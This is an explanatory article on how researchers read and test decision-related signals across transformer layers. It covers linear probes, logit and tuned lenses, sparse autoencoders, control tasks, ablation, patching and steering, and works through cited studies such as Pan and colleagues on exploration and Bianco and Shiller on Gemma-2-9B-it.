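# When decision-relevant information emerges across the layers of a transformer

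## Layers, options and the signals behind a choice

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, the model passes the text so far through a fixed sequence of processing steps called layers. Small models have a few dozen layers, and GPT-3 had 96. Researchers can record the numbers inside a model after every layer and test what they can predict from them, such as the subject of a sentence, the attractiveness of an option or the answer the model is about to give. They can predict some of these after a few layers and others only near the final layers.

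Researchers now use the order in which information emerges across layers as evidence about how models make choices. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) found signs of a model's choice in its lowest layers and signs of long-term value in much higher layers, and concluded that the model "thinks too fast". Whether such a conclusion holds depends on what a layer does and what "early" means inside a model.

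### One pass through the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In each layer, attention then brings information from other tokens into each vector, and a feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. One run through all the layers is a forward pass.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Write $h_0$ for a token's starting vector, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ for what the attention part and the feed-forward network of layer $k$ add. The state after layer $\ell$ is then, in the form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give in their survey of research on model internals:

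$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that mostly changes the size of the contributions. The input to layer 31 is the starting vector plus everything the first 30 layers have added to it.

Information in the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove information by adding its negative. A quantity that a researcher reads at layer 5 may therefore still be present at layer 50, or it may be gone. It may also remain through the final layer without any later layer using it.

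The model computes its output from the final vector only. It multiplies this vector by a matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and chooses the next token from them. An earlier layer, such as layer 10, therefore affects the answer only through the final vector, either by adding to it directly or by influencing what later layers add.

Some recent models don't use the plain sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes a scheme called Attention Residuals, in which each layer receives a weighted average of the earlier layers' outputs. The weights vary from layer to layer and with the content. The Kimi team's 2.8-trillion-parameter model K3 uses this scheme. In such a model, the output of layer 5 could have little weight at layer 20 and a lot at layer 60, so the input to one layer is a poorer guide to what is available to later layers. Pan and colleagues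 looked for value and choice in Llama 3.1 models, which use the plain sum.

### Early in the stack, early in the text

The order of a transformer's layers is separate from the order of the tokens in its reply. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that displays the layers to non-experts, explains that the model runs again for every token it writes. A reply of a hundred tokens takes a hundred runs, each going from layer 1 to the top, so layer 5 comes early in every run, even the one that produces the last token.

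Attention lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, and each layer can use only what lower layers have computed. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, illustrate the consequence with a man who takes the day off, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In experiments they cite on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, the state at the word "bank" was ambiguous in the lower layers and settled on the riverside meaning in higher ones. In their schematic version, the ambiguity disappears at layer 6, so layers 1 to 5 of every later token cannot use the result. A later question about a cash machine can then activate the wrong meaning in those layers before the right one becomes available.

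Writing the result down gets around this. Once the tokens "river bank" are in the text, they enter at the first layer, and every layer can use them.

If a choice is readable at layer 3 before the model has written anything, the signal can reflect at most three layers of computation, however long the prompt. If the same signal appears at layer 3 after the model has written a page of reasoning, it may repeat a conclusion from that page. A claim that a model chooses early therefore has to state both the layer and the place in the text.

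### An option that pays now and one that opens others

For example, a model might be playing a collecting game with twenty turns left, where the score is the number of items in the collection at the end. The prompt describes two options and asks the model to choose one by answering A or B. Option A immediately yields two new items, neither of which combines with anything. Option B yields one item, which combines with things already in the collection to make ten more.

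*Option value* is a number for how good an option is, under a definition that the experimenter states. If value is the number of items that arrive this turn, option A might be worth 2 and option B worth 1. If it is the number of items that arrive by the end of the game, A is still worth 2, but B is worth up to 11. Because the ranking depends on the definition, a report that a model "represents value" means little unless the reader knows which definition was used. *Empowerment* is the value of an option for the further possibilities it opens. In the game that Pan and colleagues used, where players combine elements to discover new ones, the element "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" leads to one.

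*Uncertainty* is about how little the player has tried something. Pan and colleagues compute it for each element from two counts, the number of turns so far, $T$, and the number of times the player has used the element, $t$:

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t+1}}$$

After 100 turns, an element the player has never used scores about 2.1 (with natural logarithms), and one used nine times scores about 0.7. The formula does not depend on what the element is good for. A model could in principle compute this score by tallying the game's history in the prompt, whereas empowerment requires some knowledge of what elements such as human and alien can be combined with.

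A *choice signal* is activity inside the model that predicts which option it will output. It is easy to confuse with a value signal. If the model usually picks the option with the highest payoff this turn, activity that tracks this turn's payoff will also predict the choice, even if it plays no part in producing it. Separating the two requires cases where they differ, such as prompts where B has the higher payoff this turn but the model still answers A. Swapping the labels also helps, because activity that predicts the letter A may be unrelated to the option it labels.

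The model's answer is *short-sighted* if it favours the near-term result over a better long-term one, which in this game means answering A. The term describes only the output, and it depends on the measure used to judge that output. With one turn left, for example, A would be the right answer. The term also doesn't imply a particular cause, because a model could answer A either because it never works out what B leads to or because it works this out and gives it no weight.

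### From recording neurons to probing layers

Neuroscientists were looking for value and choice separately before language models existed. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, whose activity follows the subjective value of the goods on offer and of the good chosen. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes three groups of cells in this area, distinguished in experiments where monkeys chose between juices. Offer value cells follow the value of an individual juice, and researchers think they supply the main input to the decision. Chosen juice cells indicate which juice the animal picks, and chosen value cells indicate how much that juice is worth to it.

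Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found groups of cells in mice that matched those in monkeys, except that the mouse cells represented the options by location and the monkey cells represented them by juice. The letters A and B in the collecting game raise the same ambiguity.

None of these recordings showed that the animals used the value signals to choose. According to Bhandari (2020), in *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*, Padoa-Schioppa himself pointed out that the signals might instead guide learning, emotion or attention. Fourteen years after the first recordings, his group tested whether the signals affect choice by passing small currents through electrodes in the same area while monkeys considered two drinks. A low current made the neurons for both drinks fire faster, but it raised the appeal of one drink more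 than the other and shifted choices in a predictable direction. A stronger current, applied while the monkey was considering one of the drinks, disrupted the valuation of that drink and made the monkey more likely to pick the other. The result does not extend to the whole region, since *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no effect from inactivating the medial part. Researchers have to interfere with a signal to learn whether an animal or a network uses it.

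In machine learning, the layer-by-layer version goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, though others were running similar tests on language networks around the same time. Alain and Bengio trained a separate simple classifier on the activity of each layer in image-recognition networks, to see how well it could name the object in the picture from that layer alone. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the probe's error fell almost without interruption from 99 per cent on the raw input to 31 per cent after the last block of layers.

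Alain and Bengio explain that this steady improvement reflects how easy the information is to extract, not how much of it there is. All the information about what is in an image is already in the pixels, and each layer can only preserve or lose it. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed next to the raw computer code of the image file. The code contains more information, but a person would recognize the danger quickly only from the photograph. A probe that succeeds at layer 40 and fails at layer 10 thus shows that the network has made the information easier to extract by layer 40, though the information may have been present from the start.

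In a transformer, Alain and Bengio's point holds for all the tokens taken together, but not for the vector of a single token. That vector gains information through the layers because attention brings it in from earlier tokens.

### Where depth stops resembling time

Layer 20 cannot start on a token until layer 19 has finished with it, so it is natural to plot layers along an axis as if they were points in time. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) use the term "layer-time dynamics" in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*. They asked language models for capitals such as that of Illinois, where Chicago competes with the correct answer, Springfield. A mid-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, tended to favour the wrong city in its intermediate layers and the right one at the end, much as a person might have to suppress a first impulse. The small GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout,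 and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model they tested, favoured the right one throughout.

Brain recordings also offer some support. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, recorded from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients listening to a story. In several language areas, activity soon after a word began corresponded best to a model's early layers, and later activity to its deeper ones. This is good evidence that the order of layers captures something about the order of processing in language comprehension, but it is not evidence about when a brain or a model makes a choice.

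A transformer's choice differs from a person's in several ways. A person who has made up their mind can act and stop deliberating, but a transformer in ordinary use runs every layer on every pass, however easy the question. If the answer A is readable at layer 5 of an 80-layer model, the remaining 75 layers can still strengthen or reverse it, and whatever they compute about option B still comes before the output. A high layer also can't send anything back to lower layers within the pass. *The Ignition Index* (2026), which uses a theory of consciousness to study language models, lists this lack of recurrence among its limitations, because depth measures how much computation has taken place rather than activity that reverberates over time.

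There may also be no single moment of decision. Apart from the rescaling, the final score of A minus the final score of B is a sum with one term for the starting vector and one for each layer's contribution. Suppose that in an 80-layer model the first 20 layers put A ahead by 3 points, the next 40 shift the balance by 4 points towards B, and the last 20 shift it back by 2, so A wins by 1. One could date the decision to the first 20 layers, where A first took the lead, or to the last 20, where it took the lead for good, and there is no arithmetical reason to prefer either date. The contributions are also not independent, since later layers respond to what earlier ones have added.

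Suppose a researcher studying the collecting game can read the model's coming answer, A, at layer 5, but can read the long-term value of B only at layer 60. The model then answers A. All 80 layers ran before the answer appeared, so this order does not by itself show that the choice was made too early for B's long-term value to affect it. Does the order still help explain why the answer is short-sighted?

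## How a signal is read from a layer and how its use is tested

The layer numbers in that example, 5 and 60, depend on the reading method as well as the model. Another method might have found the long-term value at layer 20. With any method, the researcher first runs the model on a prompt, records the vector $h_\ell$ that one token has after layer $\ell$, and applies a function to it, called a *readout*, that returns a number or a guess. A signal is *decodable* at a layer if a stated readout recovers it better than a stated baseline on data not used to fit the readout.

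### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a variable from a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. To look for empowerment in the collecting game, a researcher could run a model on several hundred prompts that each mention one element, record the vector at the element's name after layer 20, and label it with the element's empowerment, $y$. The probe's prediction is

$$\hat{y} = w^\top h_\ell + b$$

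Ridge regression, a common way to fit a probe when $y$ is a quantity, chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w^\top h_\ell^{(i)} - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error over the training prompts. The second penalises large weights, with a strength $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. For a yes-or-no variable, such as whether the model will answer A, logistic regression converts the weighted sum into a probability. The researcher fits a new probe at every layer, as Alain and Bengio did, and plots the scores against depth. The usual score for a quantity is $R^2$, the share of the variation in $y$ that the probe accounts for. The score for a yes-or-no variable is often the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

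These scores are not very informative if they come from the prompts used to fit the probe. A model's vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and when there are more entries than prompts, a linear probe without a penalty can almost always fit any labels exactly, even random ones. The researcher therefore fits the probe on some prompts and scores it on others.

A good score on the held-out prompts shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from that layer. A poor score is harder to interpret. The information may be absent or present in a form that no weighted sum can extract, or the researcher may have had too few prompts. Barez and colleagues say that researchers misuse probing when they conclude from low accuracy that a model does not encode a property.

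### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labels and no fitting, because it reuses the model's own last step. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. The lens takes the vector from an earlier layer, normalises it and multiplies it by the model's output matrix, $W_U$, as the model does with the final vector:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

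This amounts to setting everything that later layers would add to zero.

For example, a toy model might have three layers and vectors of three numbers. Its output matrix has the row (5, 0, 0) for answer A and (0, 5, 0) for answer B, so A's score is five times the first number of the normalised vector and B's is five times the second. Normalising here means dividing the vector by its length. The last column shows the gap between the two scores as a probability, assuming A and B are the only possible answers.

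| After layer | Vector | Length | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 73% |
| 2 | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 95% |
| 3 | (4, 7, 4) | 9 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 16% |

By this reading, A leads after layer 1, leads by more after layer 2, and loses to B after layer 3. Suppose the third number encodes how many items option B leads to. It rises from 0 to 3 in layer 2, which causes layer 3 to add 5 to the second number and so raise B's score. The output matrix gives the third number no weight, so the probability of A rises in layer 2 even though that layer adds the information that later makes B win. A probe trained on B's long-term value would detect that information after layer 2.

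Similarly, when nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a passage in which the word "plasma" was due to appear a second time, the model predicted it correctly, but the word ranked low in the logit lens until the last few layers. The model must have kept the word in some form, since it could copy it, but not in a form that the output matrix turns into a high score for that word.

The post explains the limitation with an imaginary model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer. The lens would return nonsense even though no information was lost. Real transformers tend to keep one format because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, but how closely they keep to it varies. In GPT-2, the lens already gave sensible guesses at the middle layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports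 that when GPT-Neo-2.7B processed a test passage, the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top guess in more than half the layers was often the token the model had last read.

### The tuned lens and what it anticipates

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to learn a translation for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, and to apply it before the output step:

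$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The model's own weights stay as they are. Training adjusts only the translation, so that the lens's probabilities $q$ come as close as possible to the model's final probabilities $p$. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

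The sum runs over all the tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the correct next word, so training does not reward it for learning things about language that the model has not learned. Belrose and colleagues trained it on one body of text and evaluated it on another, and at every depth it predicted the next token better than the logit lens did. They also identified the directions in the vector that most affect the lens and removed them from the model. These directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too.

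A lens fitted to predict the answer may also turn a clue in an early layer into the answer before the model does. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using prompts that require an intermediate step. In one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the model's depth onwards and never had "Mars" as its top guess. The logit lens returned fragments below 58 per cent, then "Mars", then "red".

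Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage in the first third of the model came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt. So if a tuned lens puts A ahead of B at a very early layer, the reading may reflect only how common A is as an answer.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to Pythia 6.9B, a mid-sized open model, as it predicted the next token in Wikipedia text. After the first layer, the top guess was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the output. Later layers overturned roughly 80 per cent of those early guesses. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model itself starts from a statistical guess and then refines it, and they ran checks on the lens to support this. Gurnee and colleagues' result suggests that some of the guessing may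 come from the lens, though they studied a different model.

Their own alternative, the Jacobian lens, replaces the trained translation with a matrix $J_\ell$, which records how a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ alters the final vectors at the same token and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. On the Mars prompt it gave "color", then Mars, then red. But it is noisy in roughly the first third of the model, where an early choice signal would be. Like the other lenses, it only describes a state. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which uses it on several versions of an open model, warns that the lens's readings are not evidence that the model uses the information.

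### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the researcher decides in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) first breaks the vectors into parts without labels, and the researcher looks for meaning in the parts afterwards. It is a small network that converts $h$ into a much longer list of units, $z$, and then rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

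ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the basic version, training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity so that only a few units are active for any one vector. Ideally, each unit then represents something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a type of error.

To find a variable such as empowerment, a researcher can correlate every unit with it across many prompts and keep the units with the strongest correlations, as Pan and colleagues did with their game. With so many units, some can correlate strongly by chance. If 30,000 units contained only noise and the researcher had 100 prompts, the strongest correlation would still be around 0.4. Choosing the units on one set of prompts and measuring their correlation on another guards against this.

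SAEs also make layers hard to compare, because each layer usually has its own. A jump in correlation between layers 30 and 31 may mean only that the second SAE happened to isolate the variable in a single unit while the first spread it over twenty. A ridge probe on the whole vector could add up those twenty weak contributions, but a search for the best single unit would miss them. SAEs also rebuild the vector imperfectly, and no unit shows what they fail to rebuild. Barez and colleagues list other faults, including units that never activate, duplicate units, and units that change when the same SAE is retrained from a different random start.

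A probe, a lens and an SAE can give three different layers for the same signal even when all three work correctly. If a probe detects B's long-term value at layer 10 and the logit lens shows B ahead only at layer 50, the information may have been present from layer 10 but affected the scores only from layer 50. Or the probe may have found something at layer 10 that no later layer used.

### Baselines and control tasks

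A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the computation in a layer. In the game, each element has a fixed empowerment value, so a probe at the word "human" can simply recognise the word and return the value it learned in training. If the same elements appear in the training and test prompts, the probe will do well on new prompts even if the model does not represent empowerment. Splitting the data by item, so that the probe is trained on some elements and tested on others, avoids this problem.

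Even when the training and test sets contain different items, a probe can get some help from the words alone, because items with similar names or meanings may have similar values. To measure this, researchers train the same kind of probe on word counts, or on the input embeddings before any layer has run. They compare this lexical baseline with the probe trained on a layer's activations to see how much the layers add.

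*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a language network from before transformers became standard, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in ELMo could reflect these labels, so a probe could learn them only by memorising which word had which label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer was barely better on parts of speech, at 97.3 per cent, but scored 92.8 per cent on the random labels, a selectivity of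 only 4.5.

Hewitt and Liang compared how well probes could read parts of speech from ELMo's two main layers. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but the second gave clearly higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). They explain that the identity of the word is easier to extract from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises. A researcher looking for the layer where parts of speech are most readable would therefore choose the first if they measured accuracy and the second if they measured selectivity.

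*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this form of the control task because it always gives a word the same label, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy in the control task is therefore pure memorising, which makes the task little like language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by how compactly it lets one describe the labels, which measures the effort of extraction as well as the accuracy. It would be a mistake to treat selectivity as a precise quantity, but a probe's success on real labels still counts for less if it can also learn random ones.

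A control has to test for the shortcut a probe could use in that particular experiment. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B, so they were detecting more than position.

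What can be read from a layer also depends on the token. If a prompt names option A before option B, the vector at A's name cannot contain anything about B at any layer, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. At the last token of the prompt, both options are available, and the model computes its answer there. A researcher who reads value at the option's name and choice at the last token is comparing vectors from different tokens. The value might be complete at the name by layer 15 but reach the last token only at layer 40.

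### Ablation, patching and steering

To learn whether the model uses what a readout recovers, the researcher has to change the activation during a run and observe the output.

*Ablation* removes part of an activation. To remove a direction $w$, such as the weights of a probe, the researcher subtracts the vector's component along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the toy model, ablating the third number after layer 2 turns (6, 2, 3) into (6, 2, 0). If layer 3 then no longer adds 5 to the second number and the model answers A, the third number contributed to the answer B. Because removing almost anything from a network can disturb it, this conclusion also requires showing that ablating random directions of a similar size has less effect.

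If removing a signal leaves the model's answer unchanged, the model may still have been using that signal. Barez and colleagues point out that it may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same result by another path. Balogh's *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a case where this explanation looks weak. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small reliably indicates which of two processing modes the model is in, yet setting it to zero changes perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by less than 0.1 per cent. Four other neurons are active at nearly the same moments and might compensate for its loss, but zeroing all five raised perplexity by only 0.2 per cent. Balogh compares the neuron to a vote counter whose removal would not change the election.

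*Patching* replaces an activation with one from another run. Gupta and colleagues had Pythia 6.9B judge whether a text was positive or negative, recorded the activation at the answer position, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they patched early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched layers beyond a transition in the middle layers. This transition came at about the layer where the tuned lens had shown the valid options moving to the top, which is good independent support for the lens in this case.

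If patching changes the output, the inserted state carries enough information to do so in the new setting. When the researcher moves the whole vector, as here, the result does not show which part of it is responsible. Patching in the early layers did not change the answer, but the early vectors may still have carried relevant information, because the remaining layers could read the multiple-choice question from the earlier tokens and overwrite what Gupta and colleagues had inserted.

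Researchers can also exchange a single part of a state. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The Jacobian lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when they exchanged the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's vectors for many concepts into a part that the Jacobian lens can express and a remainder. Exchanging the first part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder, although the remainder held about 93 per cent of the variance. A probe could in principle draw on the whole vector, including the remainder, which had little effect on this kind of answer.

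*Steering* adds a direction $v$ to the activation, with a strength $\epsilon$ that the researcher chooses:

$$h \leftarrow h + \epsilon v$$

A common choice for $v$ is the difference between the average vectors of two groups of prompts. If adding $v$ at a layer shifts the output, the later layers respond to that direction. This does not show that the model relies on the direction without the intervention, particularly if the added vector was far larger than any natural variation.

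If steering has no effect, the researcher may have steered at the wrong layer or token. *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions such as what month comes four months after May. Steering the vector of the starting month mostly worked in the first two thirds of the layers, and steering the last token with directions based on the model's answers mostly worked in the last third. Someone who steered only the month's name in a late layer could have wrongly concluded that the model ignores the month. Llama 3.1 8B answered 95 per cent of these questions correctly, which it could not have done without using the month.

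### Pain and pleasure in Gemma-2-9B-it

Bianco and Shiller (2026) combine all of these methods in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*. They told Gemma-2-9B-it, a fairly small model from Google, to choose 1, 2 or 3 and to maximise its points, with each number worth that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would bring a momentary pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The prompts gave its intensity either as a rating from 1 to 10 or in words from "extremely mild" upwards.

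With no pain or pleasure mentioned, the model chose 3 in all 50 trials. When 3 had a pain rating, the model never chose it in 498 valid trials, whether the rating was 1 or 10. When 2 had a pleasure rating, the model chose it about 98 per cent of the time, but describing the pleasure in words hardly changed its choice.

Bianco and Shiller then trained linear probes at the last token of the prompt, on layers 0 to 15 of the model's 42, counting from 0. Probes at layers 0 and 1 could already tell pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. These probes may have detected the wording of the prompt rather than an early sign of value, because every prompt contained either "pain" or "pleasure", and a single round of attention is enough to bring a trace of that word to the last token.

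Bianco and Shiller included a lexical baseline to show how much the words alone could explain. A classifier based on word counts had an AUC of 0.259, which is worse than chance. They reverse its predictions to get 0.741, and acknowledge that this is a substantial signal and that the early separation is compatible with surface wording. The 0.741 probably understates the signal in the wording, because one word appears in every pain prompt and another in every pleasure prompt, so counting words should separate the two groups perfectly.

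Bianco and Shiller report that they scored their probes on the same prompts they had fitted them to. The templates they describe produce only 36 different prompts with pain or pleasure, far fewer than the number of entries in the model's vectors. A perfect score was therefore likely at any layer where the vectors for those prompts differed.

The signal for intensity emerged more gradually. For numerical ratings of pain, $R^2$ peaked at 0.65 in the residual stream, at layers 10 and 11, and reached 0.80 in the attention output at layer 15. For pleasure, the peaks fell between layers 10 and 13. These layers are "mid-to-late", as Bianco and Shiller call them, only among the 16 they examined. Layer 15, the last of the 16, is less than two fifths of the way through the model, so the pain signal may be even stronger in later layers. The signal for pain intensity expressed in words peaked much earlier,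 at layers 1 to 3, perhaps because words such as "mild" and "excruciating" are easy to rank without any sense of how far apart they are.

Moving the probe by one token changed the scores as much as moving it by several layers. In the residual stream, the best $R^2$ for pleasure ratings rose from 0.64 at the last token to 0.81 at the token before it. This earlier token was often the digit 3 in the closing list of options, so the gain may be specific to this template.

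The probes could read the stated intensity of pain, but intensity made no visible difference to which option the model picked in these trials. The model avoided 3 as consistently when the pain was rated 1 as when it was rated 10.

Bianco and Shiller measured how each intervention changed the score of 2 minus the score of 3, which was 1.25 without intervention. They steered along the direction from the average pain vector to the average pleasure vector and, as a check, along the direction that separates 2 from 3 in the output matrix.

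| Where | Intervention | Change in the score of 2 minus 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 15 | Steering towards pleasure, strength 200 | +0.94 |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | Steering towards pain, strength 200 | −1.56 |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | Steering along the output direction, strength 200 either way | +49.81 and −59.19 |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | Patching in the average pain or pleasure vector | 0.00 |
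| Residual stream, layer 15 | Ablating the pain–pleasure direction | −0.125 |
| Attention output, layer 14 | Steering along the pain–pleasure direction, largest shifts | +2.00 and −2.19 |
| Attention output, layer 14 | Ablating the pain–pleasure direction | 0.00 |

The check shows that the small effects of the pain–pleasure direction are not due to a fault in the code. Steering along that direction had almost no effect at strengths up to 2. Bianco and Shiller warn that the very strong pushes needed to change anything can take the activations outside the range the model normally produces. The strongest push towards pain put 3 ahead of 2, which is hard to explain because pain was the penalty for choosing 3 in these prompts. At layer 13 the effect reversed, and steering towards pleasure favoured 3.

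The patching result is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal, because the inserted vectors were averages over many prompts. A better test would have swapped the states of two prompts that differ only in the feeling. Some of the tests also used few prompts and had no error estimates.

Steering the attention output at layer 14 moved the scores more than steering the residual stream at layer 15, so the later layers can respond to the pain–pleasure direction. Removing that direction from the layer 14 attention output changed nothing, so there is no sign that the model's choice depended on it there. The word "pain" may have affected the choice by another route or in one of the 26 layers above, which the experiment did not cover.

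## First readable, most readable, settled: ways to date a decision

A readout applied after every layer gives a curve. To say when a model decided, a researcher has to reduce that curve to a single layer. Different rules for doing this can give layers that are far apart, even when the model, prompts and readout stay the same.

### Four dates from one curve

Suppose a 20-layer model answers 200 questions with two options each, A and B. After every layer, a researcher applies the logit lens to the last token of the prompt, takes the higher-scoring letter as the leading option, and counts how often it is correct. Guessing would be right about half the time.

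| After layer | 1–5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (%) | 50 | 52 | 58 | 60 | 61 | 63 | 65 | 82 | 84 | 86 | 88 | 90 | 87 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The *onset* is the first layer where the signal is readable, meaning that accuracy is above the baseline by more than luck would explain. On 200 questions, guessing scores between 43 and 57 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, so the onset here is layer 7, the first layer to score above 57 per cent. The *steepest change* is at layer 12, where accuracy rises by 17 points. The *peak*, where the signal is most readable, is layer 16.

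The *settling layer* is the layer after which the leading option no longer changes. It belongs to a single question. If $\hat{y}_i^{(m)}$ is the leading option on question $i$ after layer $m$, and $L$ is the last layer, then

$$s_i = \min\{\ell : \hat{y}_i^{(m)} = \hat{y}_i^{(L)} \text{ for every } m \ge \ell\}$$

The table gives only a limit on when questions settle. Accuracy still changes between layers 17 and 18, so some questions settle at layer 18 or later. Flat accuracy from layer 18 to 20 doesn't show that all of them have settled, because equal numbers of answers could switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right. To find out when each question settles, the researcher has to follow it separately.

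The same 200 questions therefore place "the decision" at 35, 60, 80 or at least 90 per cent of the model's depth. Some of these dates are also fragile. With 5,000 questions instead of 200, a score of 52 per cent would be distinguishable from guessing, and the onset would move to layer 6 even though the model had not changed. The peak at layer 16 is only four questions higher than the score at layer 15.

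The layer where average accuracy changes most steeply is a more robust marker, but it describes the set of questions more than any individual question. If every question switched abruptly from a guess to the right answer, but at different layers, the average would climb gradually. A jump in the average means that many questions switch at the same layer.

Accuracy is also a poor way to date a choice, because the accuracy curve doesn't show when the model settles on a wrong answer, say at layer 12. The researcher has to compare the leading option at each layer with the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is right.

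### A jump in the answer letters

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) made that comparison in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets, ranging from everyday common sense (CommonsenseQA) to graduate-level science (SuperGPQA). Every question had four options, and the model had to answer immediately with a letter, without writing out any reasoning.

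After each layer they used the logit lens to rank the four letters. They then took the letter that the model finally chose and averaged its rank over the questions. If the order of the letters were random, this average, $\bar{r}_\ell$, would be 2.5. If the final choice already led on every question, it would be 1. The hard decision layer is the layer where the average falls most:

$$\ell_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\,\left(\bar{r}_{\ell-1} - \bar{r}_\ell\right)$$

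The paper's printed formula reverses the two terms, so it would select the largest rise. The text and the main table both describe the largest fall, and the reported layers fit that description.

In Qwen3-4B, the layer was 25 of 36 on all four datasets. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 26 per cent before the layer to 87 per cent after it, and the model's final accuracy was 86 per cent. The average rank of the eventual answer improved from 2.42 to 1.01, which over 100 questions means it already ranked first on 99.

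On SuperGPQA, Qwen's accuracy rose only from 24 to 40 per cent at layer 25. The average rank fell from 2.22 to 1.05, nearly as far as before, so the model settled as abruptly on wrong answers as on right ones.

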